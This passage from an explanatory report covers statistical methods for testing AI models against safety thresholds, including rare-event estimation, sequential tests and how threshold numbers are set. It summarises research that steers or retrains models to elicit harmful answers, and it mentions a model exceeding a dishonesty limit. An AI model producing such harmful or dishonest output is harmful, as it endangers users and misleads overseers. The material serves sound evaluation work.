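### One in a million

Three million clean trials is a large but not unreasonable test. If generating and grading a short response costs one cent, the test costs about $30,000. A limit of one in a billion would take three billion trials and cost about $30 million. Even the smaller test would require millions of unrelated prompts and a grader that almost never mistakes a refusal for an answer.

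Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that anyone who sets a numerical reliability requirement must also rigorously demonstrate that the software meets it. Developers of software for the most critical roles usually did not do this. The requirements were often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve, and more often beyond what they could demonstrate.

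Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the immediate trigger for that paper was requirements for failure probabilities below $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need about 340 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

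IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, takes a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding level, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. A test can be worth running even if it can't establish the required reliability on its own.

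A clean record also predicts less than people tend to expect. With a uniform prior, a model that has completed $n$ trials without a failure has only about a 50% chance of completing another $n$ without one. Under the same prior, after 3 million clean trials, its chance of handling a billion queries without a failure is about 0.3%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

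Unlike aircraft software, language models can be tested directly for rates as low as one in a million, because they are easy to copy and a short response takes seconds. But testing at this scale is infeasible for long tasks such as AISI's simulated network attack, which would require three million attempts at up to 100 million tokens each.

### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller tests

Several research groups have tried to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a query's chance of producing a harmful response its elicitation probability. A query that looks harmless in one attempt may still have a small elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test probably misses them.

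The method extrapolates from the worst queries in the test. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line in the far tail:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

The forecaster fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the score that only one query in, say, 90,000 would exceed.

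When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes and models in that experiment, the share was 72%. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

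These forecasts mostly concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption. They simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test, and nobody has checked whether the line extends to billions of queries, as they expect.

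Another approach makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations, and collect responses from that version. If the original model would produce response $x_i$ with probability $p(x_i)$ and the unsafe version with probability $q(x_i)$, the estimate from $k$ responses is

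$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that the unsafe version gives a thousand times as often counts for only a thousandth. This technique, importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

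Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single attempt per query can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful responses to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it gave only its most likely response to each. Over 10,000 attempts per query, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the queries. Rewording a query, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is little help in predicting the probability for another.

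The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually couldn't use it on a commercial model. It also depends on an automated judge, which can be wrong.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrain the weights until the event becomes frequent, but keep the altered model close enough to the original for the correction to stay stable. For one family of events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with the retraining included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. They tested events whose true probability they could verify, such as the appearance of particular words, and their larger model had only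 2.6 billion parameters.

A newer method, from *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), samples only from the original model, so it needs no second one. It regularly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in the rare event.

With errors this large, a release rule needs a guard band measured in factors of ten. If the limit is one in a million, an estimate of one in a billion would stay below it even after a 16-fold error, but an estimate of one in two million might not. There is also no exact bound to use instead, because an altered model may not fail in all the ways the original does, which usually makes the estimate too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the best method depends on how heavily underestimates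 are penalized relative to overestimates. A method that tended to overestimate did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. For a catastrophic risk, it is probably better to overestimate.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testing whether a language model helps untrained people with dangerous laboratory work requires observing novices in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigning 153 novices to two groups. Both groups had internet access, and one also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

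The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

If a policy required stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles novices' success, simply comparing 0.79 with 2 would easily clear the models. Under the confidence-bound rule, the result would be undecided because the interval includes 2. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which they added after seeing the low completion rates. It estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence. The credible interval also includes both no effect and a doubling.

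The trial was the largest of its kind. It was designed to have 90% power with about 75 people per group, assuming success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and with so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

By a rough calculation, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people per group. If the models made no difference, ruling out a doubling would take about 500 per group. Few organisations could run an eight-week laboratory course for a thousand people before each release.

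An outcome that more people reach gives more information per participant. In cell culture, the most achievable of the later tasks, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Their estimated probability that the models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Partial progress and completion are different quantities, though, so a threshold for one can't simply be applied to the other. A larger pilot would also have revealed the low success rates before anyone fixed the sample size.

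Even a decisive result would soon have been out of date, because the trial used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warned against using the trial to estimate the worst case for the most advanced systems.

### Testing until the model passes

Cheap tests create the opposite problem, because a developer who fails one can simply run another. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a model at the threshold, the chance of at least one pass in five independent attempts is

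$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%.$$

After 14 attempts, the chance of passing at least once is over 50%. A developer might, in good faith, change the model slightly and retest it after each failure, but if the changes do nothing, the model will eventually pass by luck. The same problem arises when a developer tests 20 versions from one training run and releases whichever scores best. If every version has a true rate of exactly 5%, the chance that at least one passes the 400-prompt test is about one half, provided each version gets fresh prompts.

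Reusing the same prompts across repeated tests lowers the chance of a lucky pass, because the results are correlated. But it also lets the team tune the model to those prompts, which is a worse problem.

A plan can allow retests if it sets a stricter confidence level for each attempt in advance. If it allows five attempts and requires 99% confidence on each instead of 95%, the total chance of a false pass stays below 5%. With 400 new prompts per attempt, the acceptance number drops from 12 to 10. A model with a true rate of 2.5% would pass the first attempt about 58% of the time and would almost certainly pass within five. This only works if the developer reports every attempt, including the failed ones.

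### Stopping a test early

Checking the results during a test is another form of retesting. Suppose an evaluator recalculates the ordinary 95% bound after every prompt and stops the first time it falls below 5%. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass about 17% of the time within 400 prompts. With no limit on the number of prompts, it would be certain to pass eventually.

A fixed sample avoids this because the evaluator decides only at the end. It is also the easiest design for an outsider to check. But it wastes trials when the answer is obvious early. Statisticians have two main remedies.

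The older one is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator picks a safe rate $p_1$ as well as the threshold $p_0$, and after each prompt calculates how much more probable the results so far are under the safe rate:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

For roughly a 5% chance of a false pass and 90% power, the model passes when $\Lambda$ reaches 18 and fails when it drops to about 0.105. Otherwise the evaluator sends another prompt. With rates of 2.5% and 5%, each refusal raises $\Lambda$ by 2.6% and each answer halves it. A model that refuses everything passes after 112 prompts, and each answer adds about 28 prompts. A model that answers four of its first 24 prompts fails at the fourth answer. The invented result of 14 answers in 400 is still between the two limits, and the model would pass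 if it refused the next 99 prompts.

On average, this test needs about 300 prompts for a model at 2.5%, compared with 506 for the fixed sample. That agrees with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who report average savings of up to 40% when the dangerous capability is absent. By chance, a test can still run past 506 prompts, so the plan needs a maximum number of prompts and a rule for what to conclude about a model that reaches it.

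A one-sided test can suit monitoring after release. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) describes a test that stops only when the evidence shows that a machine is unsafe. A safe machine has a high chance of never triggering a stop, however long the test runs.

The newer remedy is an always-valid interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every point in the evaluation at once. The evaluator can check the results at any time, stop for any reason and restart later. One way to build a statistical test with this property is to average the probability of the results over all rates from 0 to 5%, then divide that average by the probability of the results at exactly 5%. If the true rate is 5%, this ratio starts at 1 and does not rise on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

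This freedom requires more trials. Under this version, a model that refuses everything passes after 88 prompts instead of 59, and after 400 prompts the evaluator can allow only 8 answers instead of 12. That is reasonable when nobody can commit to a schedule. If trials are expensive and the evaluator can specify a realistic safe rate in the plan, Wald's test will usually be the better choice.

### Why Bayesians treat stopping differently

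For a Bayesian, the reason a test stopped usually makes no difference to the conclusion. Suppose the evaluator gets the 14th answer on the 400th prompt. The plan may have been to send 400 prompts or to continue until the 14th answer. In both cases, the probability of the data is $p^{14}(1-p)^{386}$ times a constant that cancels in the posterior, so the probability that the model is safe is the same.

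The hypothesis test does depend on the plan, because it counts results that could have happened but didn't. A model at the threshold would do this well or better 9.9% of the time under the first plan and 6.3% of the time under the second. Bayesians find it strange that identical responses can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on what the evaluator intended.

The defence is that a regulator has to worry about what developers do over many tests. A developer who uses a uniform prior and stops as soon as the posterior probability of safety reaches 95% will clear a model exactly at the 5% threshold about as often as one who keeps checking the ordinary bound. The Bayesian claim is that at least 95% of the models cleared this way will be safe. That is true if the prior matches the models developers actually submit, but not if most of those models are just over the threshold.

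A regulator can still check the error rate of a Bayesian rule that allows early stopping, but has to simulate the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, instead of working from a single acceptance number.

### Several thresholds at once

A release plan may cover ten capabilities, each with its own test. Whether the evaluator has to correct for multiple testing depends on how the plan combines the results.

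The developer needs a correction if it will make a separate claim about each capability and wants all the claims to be right. If all ten capabilities are exactly at their thresholds and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false claim of absence is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which is valid whether or not the tests are independent, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, so each test is held to 0.5%. A clean run against a 5% threshold then takes 104 trials instead of 59.

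The Simes method, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also include, can be more sensitive than Bonferroni. The evaluator finds each test's p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable if the capability is at its threshold, and sorts the $m$ values from smallest to largest. The method rejects the claim that every capability is present if, for at least one $i$, the $i$th value is no more than $i\times5\%/m$. With two tests and p-values of 3% and 4%, Bonferroni rejects nothing, because both are above 2.5%, but Simes rejects the claim, because the second value is below 5%. This shows that at least one capability is absent, but not which one. The method also requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

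The count has to include every comparison the developer makes, even those it doesn't report. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant, even though the test had 14,042 questions.

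No correction for multiple tests is necessary if a model must pass every test to be released. An unsafe model has at least one capability on the wrong side of its threshold. It passes the test for that capability at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only lower its chance of release. A Bonferroni correction would make each test unnecessarily strict.

Requiring a model to pass every test makes a safe model more likely to fail overall. If a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing them all is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 99% power per test. For a model with a true rate of 2.5% and a threshold of 5%, each test then needs roughly 830 prompts instead of 506. If the results are positively correlated, as they may be when one filter handles all ten topics, the chance of passing every test is higher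 than 35%.

A developer in this position will want to repeat only the tests the model failed. This gives a dangerous capability a second chance to go undetected, which raises the limit on false passes from 5% to almost 10%. Running each attempt at 97.5% confidence brings the limit back to 5%.

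## Where threshold numbers come from and how to handle placeholders

A plan can limit false passes to 5% and still protect nobody if its threshold is badly chosen. In the 400-prompt test, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% lowers the acceptance number from 12 to 10. At 95% confidence, lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% reduces the acceptance number to 3, and with a threshold of 1% the model passes only if it answers none of the prompts. The choice of threshold can therefore matter more than most of the statistical choices, yet xAI published its 50% limit on dishonesty without explaining why that rate was acceptable.

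A reader who sees only a threshold of "5%" can't tell whether it came from an estimate of harm, the scores of human experts, the score of an earlier model, a convention, or a guess that someone entered to finish the plan.

### Working back from tolerable harm

The most direct justification starts with the harm. Let $H$ be the number of serious harms a year that a regulator would tolerate from a model, and $N$ the number of attempts a year to get restricted answers from it. Let $h$ be the probability that an answer leads to a harm that would not have happened otherwise. A model that answers a share $p$ of the attempts causes $Nph$ harms a year on average, so the highest tolerable answer rate is

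$$p_{\max}=\frac{H}{N\,h}.$$

Suppose the regulator would tolerate one harm a year, people make 20,000 attempts a year, and one answer in 1,000 leads to harm. The maximum answer rate is then $1/(20{,}000\times0.001)$, or 5%. That could be a well-founded threshold, but only if the inputs are about right. The table shows what happens if some of them are wrong by a factor of ten.

| Change to the inputs | Maximum answer rate | Clean prompts needed at 95% confidence |
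|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 59 |
| One input ten times less favourable | 0.5% | 598 |
| Two inputs ten times less favourable | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| All three ten times less favourable | 0.005% | about 59,900 |
| One input ten times more favourable | 50% | 5 |
| Two or more ten times more favourable | no limit | – |

The tolerable harm $H$ is a value judgement, so more research won't settle it. The other two inputs, $N$ and $h$, are empirical. A developer can estimate $N$ from the requests its filters flag, but $h$ is much harder to estimate because there may be few or no known cases to learn from.

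It is unlikely that both estimates are ten times too low. Suppose instead that $N$ and $h$ each have a 95% chance of being within a factor of ten of the estimate, with independent errors that are equally likely in either direction. The product $Nh$ then has a 95% chance of being within a factor of about 26. The maximum answer rate could be as low as 0.2%, or a limit might not be needed.

The middle of that range is still 5%, but a regulator who wants to keep the expected harm to one a year needs a lower threshold. $Nh$ can be much higher than estimated, which raises its average to about four times its middle value, so the threshold should be about 1.3%. The result for the invented model that answered 14 of 400 prompts was undecided at 5%, but the model clearly exceeds a 1.3% threshold, since the lower 95% bound on its answer rate is about 2.1%.

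The formula also treats every answer as equally dangerous. If one attacker gets a working recipe and posts it online, later answers to the same question add little harm, so the limit on the first answer should be much stricter. The derivation is still worth doing because it gives people who disagree about "5%" something specific to investigate. If one thinks $h$ is 1 in 1,000 and the other thinks it is 1 in 100, they can look for evidence.

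### Asking experts to link scores to risk

Capability thresholds lack an established link between a benchmark score and the harm that a model with that score could do. Some researchers ask experts to estimate this link. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a workshop in which participants linked scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, to probabilities in a model of cyber risk. The study presents this as a preliminary demonstration that could give "indicative" estimates for future models. It suggests using more participants, allowing longer discussion and covering other steps of an attack.

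*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller procedure. It uses expert elicitation, borrowed from industries such as nuclear power, because the preferable option, a direct formula from capability to risk, is not available. The method divides capability into five levels, each represented by a benchmark task. For each level, experts give a best guess and an interval for every parameter in the risk model. They first work alone, then discuss their answers and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second set of estimates. This follows the established IDEA protocol, which aims to reduce overconfidence. A risk model with 20 parameters would need 100 estimates from each expert in each round, so the experts do the work in their own time over a longer period.

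A hypothetical example shows how such estimates could produce a threshold. Suppose 1,000 groups a year attempt a certain attack, 1% succeed without AI, and a regulator would tolerate up to five extra successes a year. Experts estimate that a model at the second capability level would raise the success rate to 1.3%, and a model at the third level would raise it to 2%. The second level would therefore add 3 successes and the third would add 10, so the regulator would set the threshold at the third level. But if the experts' interval for the second level runs from 1.1% to 1.9%, that level could add from 1 to 9 successes, and a cautious regulator would set the threshold there instead.

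The experts' intervals are also opinions. Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, an expert on AI-assisted attacks may never learn whether an estimate was right. METR lists Cybench as an example benchmark in a template for company safety policies, but cautions that Cybench scores have no clear mapping to real-world harm. Elicitation fills that gap with documented judgement, which is better than undocumented judgement but not precise enough to justify decimal places.

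### Whether to state how much risk is too much

The input $H$ is a simple example of a risk threshold, the level above which risk is too high. A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model too dangerous. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part if risk estimates become more reliable.

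The spread in the table above supports their caution. A company that had to show its model causes less than one harm a year could reach almost any conclusion by adjusting $N$ and $h$, but it would have less room to adjust the result of a fixed test.

As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that doesn't state how much risk it will tolerate still sets a tolerance through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders then find it hard to scrutinise. Stating the tolerance also lets people see when the company later weakens its standards. Similarly, if a company sets a capability threshold without stating the risk behind it, nobody can check whether the threshold is at the right level.

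Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, universities and civil society should help set the thresholds as well as check them, because the risks fall on everyone. It compares AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of safety. A developer's staff may know more about $N$ and $h$ than anyone else, which is a reason to let them supply evidence about those inputs, but it gives them no special authority over $H$.

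### Acceptance criteria in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes close to the combination that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. The code is optional, since companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

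A company that signs the code must define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though they can also include risk estimates or measures of how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company must then describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. It may use a different kind of criterion only if tiers don't suit the risk and the code doesn't specify the risk by name.

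This partly addresses Levy and Perl's complaint that regulators leave acceptable risk undefined. But the company still chooses the tiers, and the code gives no numbers or confidence level. Estimates of probability and severity can be entirely qualitative, such as "moderate", so a company could measure a tier precisely but justify it with only a qualitative estimate.

The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for more than sampling error. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in capability after the test, and for safeguards that people get around or switch off. It must also allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, and take into account how accurate similar assessments have been.

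Suppose a tier begins at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. Past tests have understated success rates by a factor of 1.5, and the developer expects better tools to raise them by another factor of 1.2 after release. The true rate after release could then reach 1.8 times the measured one, so for the model to stay below the tier, the upper confidence bound on the measured rate has to be below $50\%/1.8$, or about 28%. Each factor needs its own evidence. A developer that has never compared its old assessments with later results has no record to base the 1.5 on.

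The European Commission's code doesn't allow a company to proceed unless it can show that the risk is acceptable. If it can't, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. If it goes ahead, it has to report its safety margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

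### The score of a human expert

A developer that can't estimate harm may use human performance as the threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones, lists reference scores. Human experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, and the average expert scored 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, a related test. To be conservative, METR suggests setting thresholds significantly below the scores of both the experts and the reference models.

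Expert scores are measurable and easy to understand, but a model that matches an expert on a test is not necessarily dangerous. Ho and Berg concluded that low scores on biology benchmarks are more informative than high ones, so a human baseline is better suited to ruling out a capability than to establishing one.

The baseline also has sampling error, which is easy to overlook when planning an evaluation. If 20 experts took a test and their scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% interval for the average expert would extend almost 5 points either way. A model that scores 76% against a baseline of 79% could be above or below the average expert, even if its own score were exact. The baseline also depends on who counts as an expert, how long they had and whether they could search the internet.

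METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a longer template for companies that follow the EU code, also uses human performance. One tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. METR justifies the tier by describing the damage such a model could do to infrastructure, but doesn't explain why that damage calls for a threshold of eight hours rather than four or sixteen. The human baseline provides the unit, hours of expert work, but someone still has to choose the number.

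### No worse than the model before

A developer can also require a new model to be about as safe as the one it replaces. If the old model's risk was acceptable, the developer doesn't need to estimate harm. Users have also already tested the old model in ways that no laboratory could.

The usual mistake is to test both models, find no statistically significant difference and call them equally safe. In a small test, even a large difference may not be significant. A non-inferiority test avoids this by putting the burden of proof on the new model. The developer first fixes a margin $m$, the largest worsening it would tolerate. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least that much:

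$$p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}\ge m.$$

The new model passes only if the upper confidence bound on the difference is below $m$. For large samples, that means

$$\hat p_{\text{new}}-\hat p_{\text{old}}+1.645\,\text{SE}<m,$$

where the hats mark observed rates and SE is the standard error of the difference.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point. The old model answers 60 of 2,000 restricted queries (3%), and the new one answers 65 of another 2,000 (3.25%). The difference is 0.25 points with a standard error of about 0.55 points, so the upper bound is about 1.16 points and the new model doesn't pass. Giving both models the same 2,000 prompts could make the standard error much smaller. Suppose they both answered 50 of them, the old model alone answered 10 more, and the new model alone answered 15 more. Only the 25 prompts on which they differ contribute to the standard error, which falls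 to 0.25 points. The upper bound is then about 0.66 points, and the new model passes.

The developer must fix the margin before seeing these results. Otherwise, it could choose 1.2 points and pass either way. The margin is another threshold that needs a justification, which the harm formula can provide. With the central inputs from earlier, an extra percentage point means one more serious harm every five years.

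*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses a non-inferiority test to check whether a classifier will work on a new user's data. The new data is unlabelled, so the filter uses signals such as the classifier's confidence to estimate the probability that each prediction is correct. It then tests whether average accuracy has dropped by more than a preset margin, and returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive". On satellite images of land use, it detected every drop of more than 3%. The error guarantee depends on the estimates being accurate for the new data. Pouget and colleagues say one can't generally assume this, so they also propose adjusting the margin.

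Comparing each new model with the previous one can hide a gradual decline in safety or a gradual gain in capability. Comparing every model with the same reference, or setting an absolute ceiling, prevents this. Stelling and colleagues see a similar danger in policies that measure risk relative to competitors, because all companies could weaken their standards together.

An earlier model can also mark the dangerous side of a threshold. In its longer template, METR presumes that a model has reached the biological-weapons tier if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those three models had applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, without proof that the models were dangerous. METR would drop the presumption if better evidence, such as a laboratory trial with people, suggested otherwise. Hong and colleagues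 ran such a trial with 153 novices, but the result was too uncertain to settle the matter.

### Round numbers

Many thresholds are round numbers, such as 5%, 50% or a doubling. A shared convention lets people compare companies and makes it harder for one company to pick a figure that suits its model. But a convention from one setting is not evidence for using the same number in another. The 5% error rate used in statistics, for example, is no basis for deciding how many restricted queries a model can safely answer.

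Round numbers can also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting accept that this threshold may have been appropriate when it covered only a handful of models. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or explore other measures, and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

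### Placeholders

A placeholder threshold is a number written into a plan before anyone has justified it with a harm estimate, a baseline or pilot data. This is fine in a draft, because a team needs some number to work out how many prompts to buy, and a concrete guess often provokes more useful objections than a blank space.

The clearest placeholder is a blank. In its template for less advanced developers, METR leaves empty lines for the threshold scores beside the reference scores, and describes many of the details as "illustrative or placeholders". xAI's first draft used "<X%" with an example figure. Meta does something similar for whole categories of harm in version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, listing outcomes that warrant investigation now but need more research before it can rigorously measure them and treat them as catastrophic outcomes under the framework.

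In METR's longer template, some example thresholds are complete sentences with numbers, and only the surrounding notes show that they are illustrative. METR tells developers to feel free to adopt other commitments and warns that the safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers. In the November 2025 version, METR added that it did not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. METR also says on its *Published company policies* page that its example drafts are illustrative and not recommendations.

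### How a guess becomes policy

METR has released the longer template into the public domain as an editable document so that companies can adapt it. If a company deleted the bracketed notes and kept the sentences, its policy would have an eight-hour threshold with no sign that the figure was an example. METR estimated in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of at least 11.3 hours. That estimate used different tasks, but a company that copied the eight-hour figure in August 2025 might have found it out of date within a year.

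The same number can also be used with different meanings. In an earlier version of the template, METR set a tier at roughly a doubling of the growth rate of effective computing power. In the August 2025 version, the tier is a model that more than doubles how fast machine-learning researchers work. Anthropic's threshold is two years of past progress in one year. These are three different quantities, and doubling one need not double the others. It isn't clear that anyone copied the figure, but a reader who sees "2×" in all three could easily take it for an established standard.

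Because of anchoring, people's estimates tend to stay close to a figure they have already seen, even when they know it is arbitrary. If the draft threshold is 5%, reviewers may argue about whether 3% or 8% would be better without anyone suggesting 0.1%. Experts calibrating a threshold should therefore give their own estimates before they see the placeholder.

A placeholder threshold then loses any remaining sign that it is provisional when someone copies it into a table. Suppose an engineer writes "5%, to be confirmed" in a draft. In the model's safety report, a table with columns for threshold, result and verdict lists it as "5%, 3.5%, pass". A year later, the team testing the next model cites that report as the source of the threshold. Nobody has lied, but the only justification for the 5% is now that the company used it last time.

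### Rules for handling a placeholder

The simplest safeguard is to label the number with its status and source wherever it appears, including in tables, for example "5% (placeholder, test team's guess)". The label adds a few words, but it is the only safeguard that stays with the number when someone copies it.

Labeling a threshold as a placeholder won't stop a developer from relying on it, so the evaluation plan should also bar any pass based on it. A result on the unsafe side of a placeholder can trigger a review, but one on the safe side can't support a claim that the model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a broader version of this argument in *Declare and Justify*. They want developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts to review the justifications. They argue that if the assumptions are unjustified, the results don't support conclusions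 about the model beyond the specific tests, though they would still run the tests because the information is useful. Similarly, METR's earlier template lets a company run less rigorous evaluations if it marks them as preliminary and doesn't use them as the sole basis for accepting a risk.

This could block every release, since few thresholds have a proper justification. Barnett and Thiergart largely accept that, and would have regulators halt development when the assumptions are inadequately justified. A less drastic reading is that the developer can't cite the 5% and must either make its case from other evidence, such as a non-inferiority test against a model with a good record, or start with a small group of users.

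A placeholder needs a named owner, a calibration method with a budget, and an expiry date, or it will stay in the plan by default. The method might be a harm estimate, an expert elicitation or a study of human performance. The number should lapse when the date passes. Twelve months is a reasonable maximum, because companies that sign the EU code have to reassess their frameworks at least that often after placing a model on the market. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, so an expiry date tied to the next policy version might come sooner.

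Until someone has calibrated the threshold, the developer should report results over a range of thresholds. For 14 answers in 400 prompts, the report can say that the model passes at any threshold above 5.4%, fails at any threshold below 2.1%, and that the result is undecided in between. A reader who thinks the right threshold is 1% or 10% can then see the verdict. The report should also show which inputs would justify each threshold, or readers may pick the one that gives the answer they want.

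The developer must set the final threshold before anyone sees the data used for the decision. Pilot data can help estimate the grader's errors or choose the number of prompts, but they can't show what answer rate is tolerable. If a pilot finds a rate of 4% and the team then sets the limit at 5%, the limit is based on how the model already behaves.

After that, every change should go into a public log with the old value, the new value, the date and the reason. The EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why a company has updated its framework. METR's template for less advanced developers also calls for a committee to approve changes at least two weeks before they take effect. A log won't prevent a company from loosening a threshold after a bad result, but it lets others see that the change came soon after the result.

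### Whether a rough binding number is better than none

Supporters of rough numbers can point out that the alternative is more often a promise to use judgement than a good number, and that the promise comes from a company that profits from releasing the model. Newman and colleagues describe thresholds for intolerable risk as one of the only mechanisms by which companies may be willing to turn down a release. They recommend adding safety margins to cover uncertainty rather than waiting. Outsiders can also check a model's results against a rough limit, as they could when one of xAI's models scored 71.9% against the company's limit of 50%. Once a number is public, critics can demand the reasoning behind it.

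But a bad number can do harm. Barnett and Thiergart warn against evaluations that give a false sense of security. A company that stays under a 5% limit can claim to have met its safety standard even if the tolerable rate was 0.2%, and its engineers have little reason to improve a model that already passes. If the number is far too strict, the company will probably ignore or remove it, and people may take the next threshold less seriously.

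Which side is right depends mainly on how the developer uses the number. With the uncertainty in the harm example, a limit of 5% has about an even chance of being too lax, so it is a poor basis for clearing a model. A number that only triggers a closer look can be much lower. If the developer sets the trigger at 0.5%, a tenth of its best estimate, the chance that it is too lax falls to about 8%, but the developer will have to review many models that turn out to be safe.

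## A vague threshold rewritten as a full specification

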